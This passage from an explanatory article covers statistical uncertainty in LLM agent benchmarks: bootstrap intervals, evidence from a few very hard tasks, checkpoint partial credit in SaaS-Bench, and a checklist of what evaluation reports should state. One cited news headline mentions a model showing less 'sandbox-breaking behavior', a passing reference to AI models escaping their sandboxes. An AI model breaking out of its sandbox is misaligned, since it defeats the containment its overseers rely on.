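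Other evaluators resample tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) draws 10,000 bootstrap samples from its pass-or-fail task results and reports 95% margins of 1 to 14 points. About 50 independent tasks give a 14-point margin for a score near 50%. *FlyAOC* resamples genes, its equivalent of tasks, and warns that its intervals don't describe repeated runs. Luck in the run still widens those intervals, because it affects each gene's result. The paper describes small differences between models as patterns in the scores, not as established effects.

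A company can also be careful without publishing an interval. When Mercor compared two releases of Fable 5 on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, they scored 43.6% and 43.3%, and Mercor called the difference well within the margin of error. Mercor was right, because the difference is 0.3 points and Wang's rule of thumb gives a margin of about 4.4 points for one episode per task.

Missing error bars are part of a wider lack of detail. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, agent software, model settings, cost and failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, while four papers on older static tests, such as question answering, averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers could have afforded more tasks.

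### Can a few very hard tasks be enough?

One defense of small benchmarks is that success on a very hard task is stronger evidence of ability, because an agent can't succeed by guessing. This argument fits FrontierSWE v2 well, where strong models often work for close to 20 hours on a task such as translating a physics program into another programming language.

This argument is right when the question is whether a model has an ability at all. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. For one, it finished a calculation about black holes in very small universes that physicists had found too laborious in 2003. A single result like this disproves the claim that the model can't do such work.

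One solved problem is little evidence of how often a model would succeed. If a model attempts one randomly drawn problem and solves it, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Published breakthroughs provide even less information, because they are selected successes and are often published without the number of problems the model tried and failed to solve.

Wang adds that an evaluator would usually learn almost nothing from a benchmark made of such problems, because nearly every attempt would fail. Once agents succeed regularly, the usual statistics apply again.

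Luck can affect a comparison even if neither model guesses. Wang suggests imagining a predictor that mixes the results of two models. Suppose each model solves five of 20 hard tasks, with no overlap, and a coin toss decides which model's result to use for each task. The mixture solves five tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A score of seven would not show that the mixture is better than either model, although every success came from a model that solved the task without guessing.

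Most SaaS-Bench tasks take more than 100 steps, and a task counts as solved only if every check passes, so each success is impressive. But the best model solved only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%), and several others solved two, so their ranking depends on a handful of tasks. A paired test of four successes against two can't give a p-value below 0.5, however much the solved tasks overlap.

### More information from each task

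Job interviews often rely on only a few hard problems, yet employers learn a lot from them. According to Wang, this is because interviewers pay attention to how a candidate solves each problem and whether the solution seems memorized. But an agent evaluation may run for hours and return only a pass or a fail. Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably need to produce more information per task.

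An evaluation can get more information from each task by scoring intermediate results. In SaaS-Bench, each task has a set of weighted checkpoints, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right amount. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points on a task that involved processing an expense claim in three applications, but it dated a bill one day too early. Under pass-or-fail scoring, this attempt would get the same score as one that achieved nothing.

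Partial scores can make an average more precise because they usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores. If checkpoint scores on the 106 tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of their average would be 2.4 points. Pass-or-fail scores with the same average of 44% would have a standard error of 4.8 points.

However, checkpoints don't add independent tasks. In another SaaS-Bench task, Opus 4.6 registered a customer as a person instead of a company. The model lost only one point for this directly, but four later checks worth nine points also failed because they looked for the company's records. An evaluator should therefore combine the checkpoints into one score per task, then calculate the interval from the task scores. The same applies to ProgramBench, which uses more than 247,000 automated tests to grade 200 programming tasks. Anthropic bases its intervals for that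 benchmark on the variation between tasks.

Partial credit also measures something different from task completion. On SaaS-Bench, GPT-5.5 earned 43.8% of checkpoint credit and GPT-5.4 earned 37.0%, but GPT-5.4 completed four tasks and GPT-5.5 only two. A customer who needs finished work should look at completed tasks, while a developer looking for signs of progress may prefer checkpoint scores. The top three models' checkpoint scores, between 43.2% and 43.9%, are too close to rank them. Scores for four models rose by roughly 8 points when the best of three attempts at each task counted, so the variation due to luck between attempts is much larger than these gaps.

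*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) classified 44 agent benchmark papers by scoring level and found a severe shortage of benchmarks that score single turns or milestones rather than only whole episodes.

### What to report

The most useful addition to any report is a file with the result of every episode, labeled by task. Readers can then repeat the audit above or group the tasks differently. The report itself should state:

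- The number of distinct tasks, separately from the number of episodes.
- The number of task families, what defines them, and the share of tasks in the largest one.
- The number of episodes per task for each agent, and how refusals, crashes and timeouts count. When Vals AI counted tasks that needed help from a fallback model as failures, Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 85% to 79%.
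- The value of ρ for each agent and, for a comparison, the standard deviation of the differences between tasks. In the invented example, ρ is about 0.78 for A and 0.88 for B.
- The number of distinct tasks in each difficulty stratum and each outcome class.
- What the score speaks for: either the listed tasks or a described population. If the evaluator ran only part of a benchmark, Huang recommends also stating how the tasks were selected, which groups they had to cover, what lead counts as a win, what rule decides it, and how many comparisons may remain unresolved.
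- How the interval was computed, including whether it is a standard error or a 95% margin, which unit the calculation treats as independent, and how many comparisons the evaluator made.
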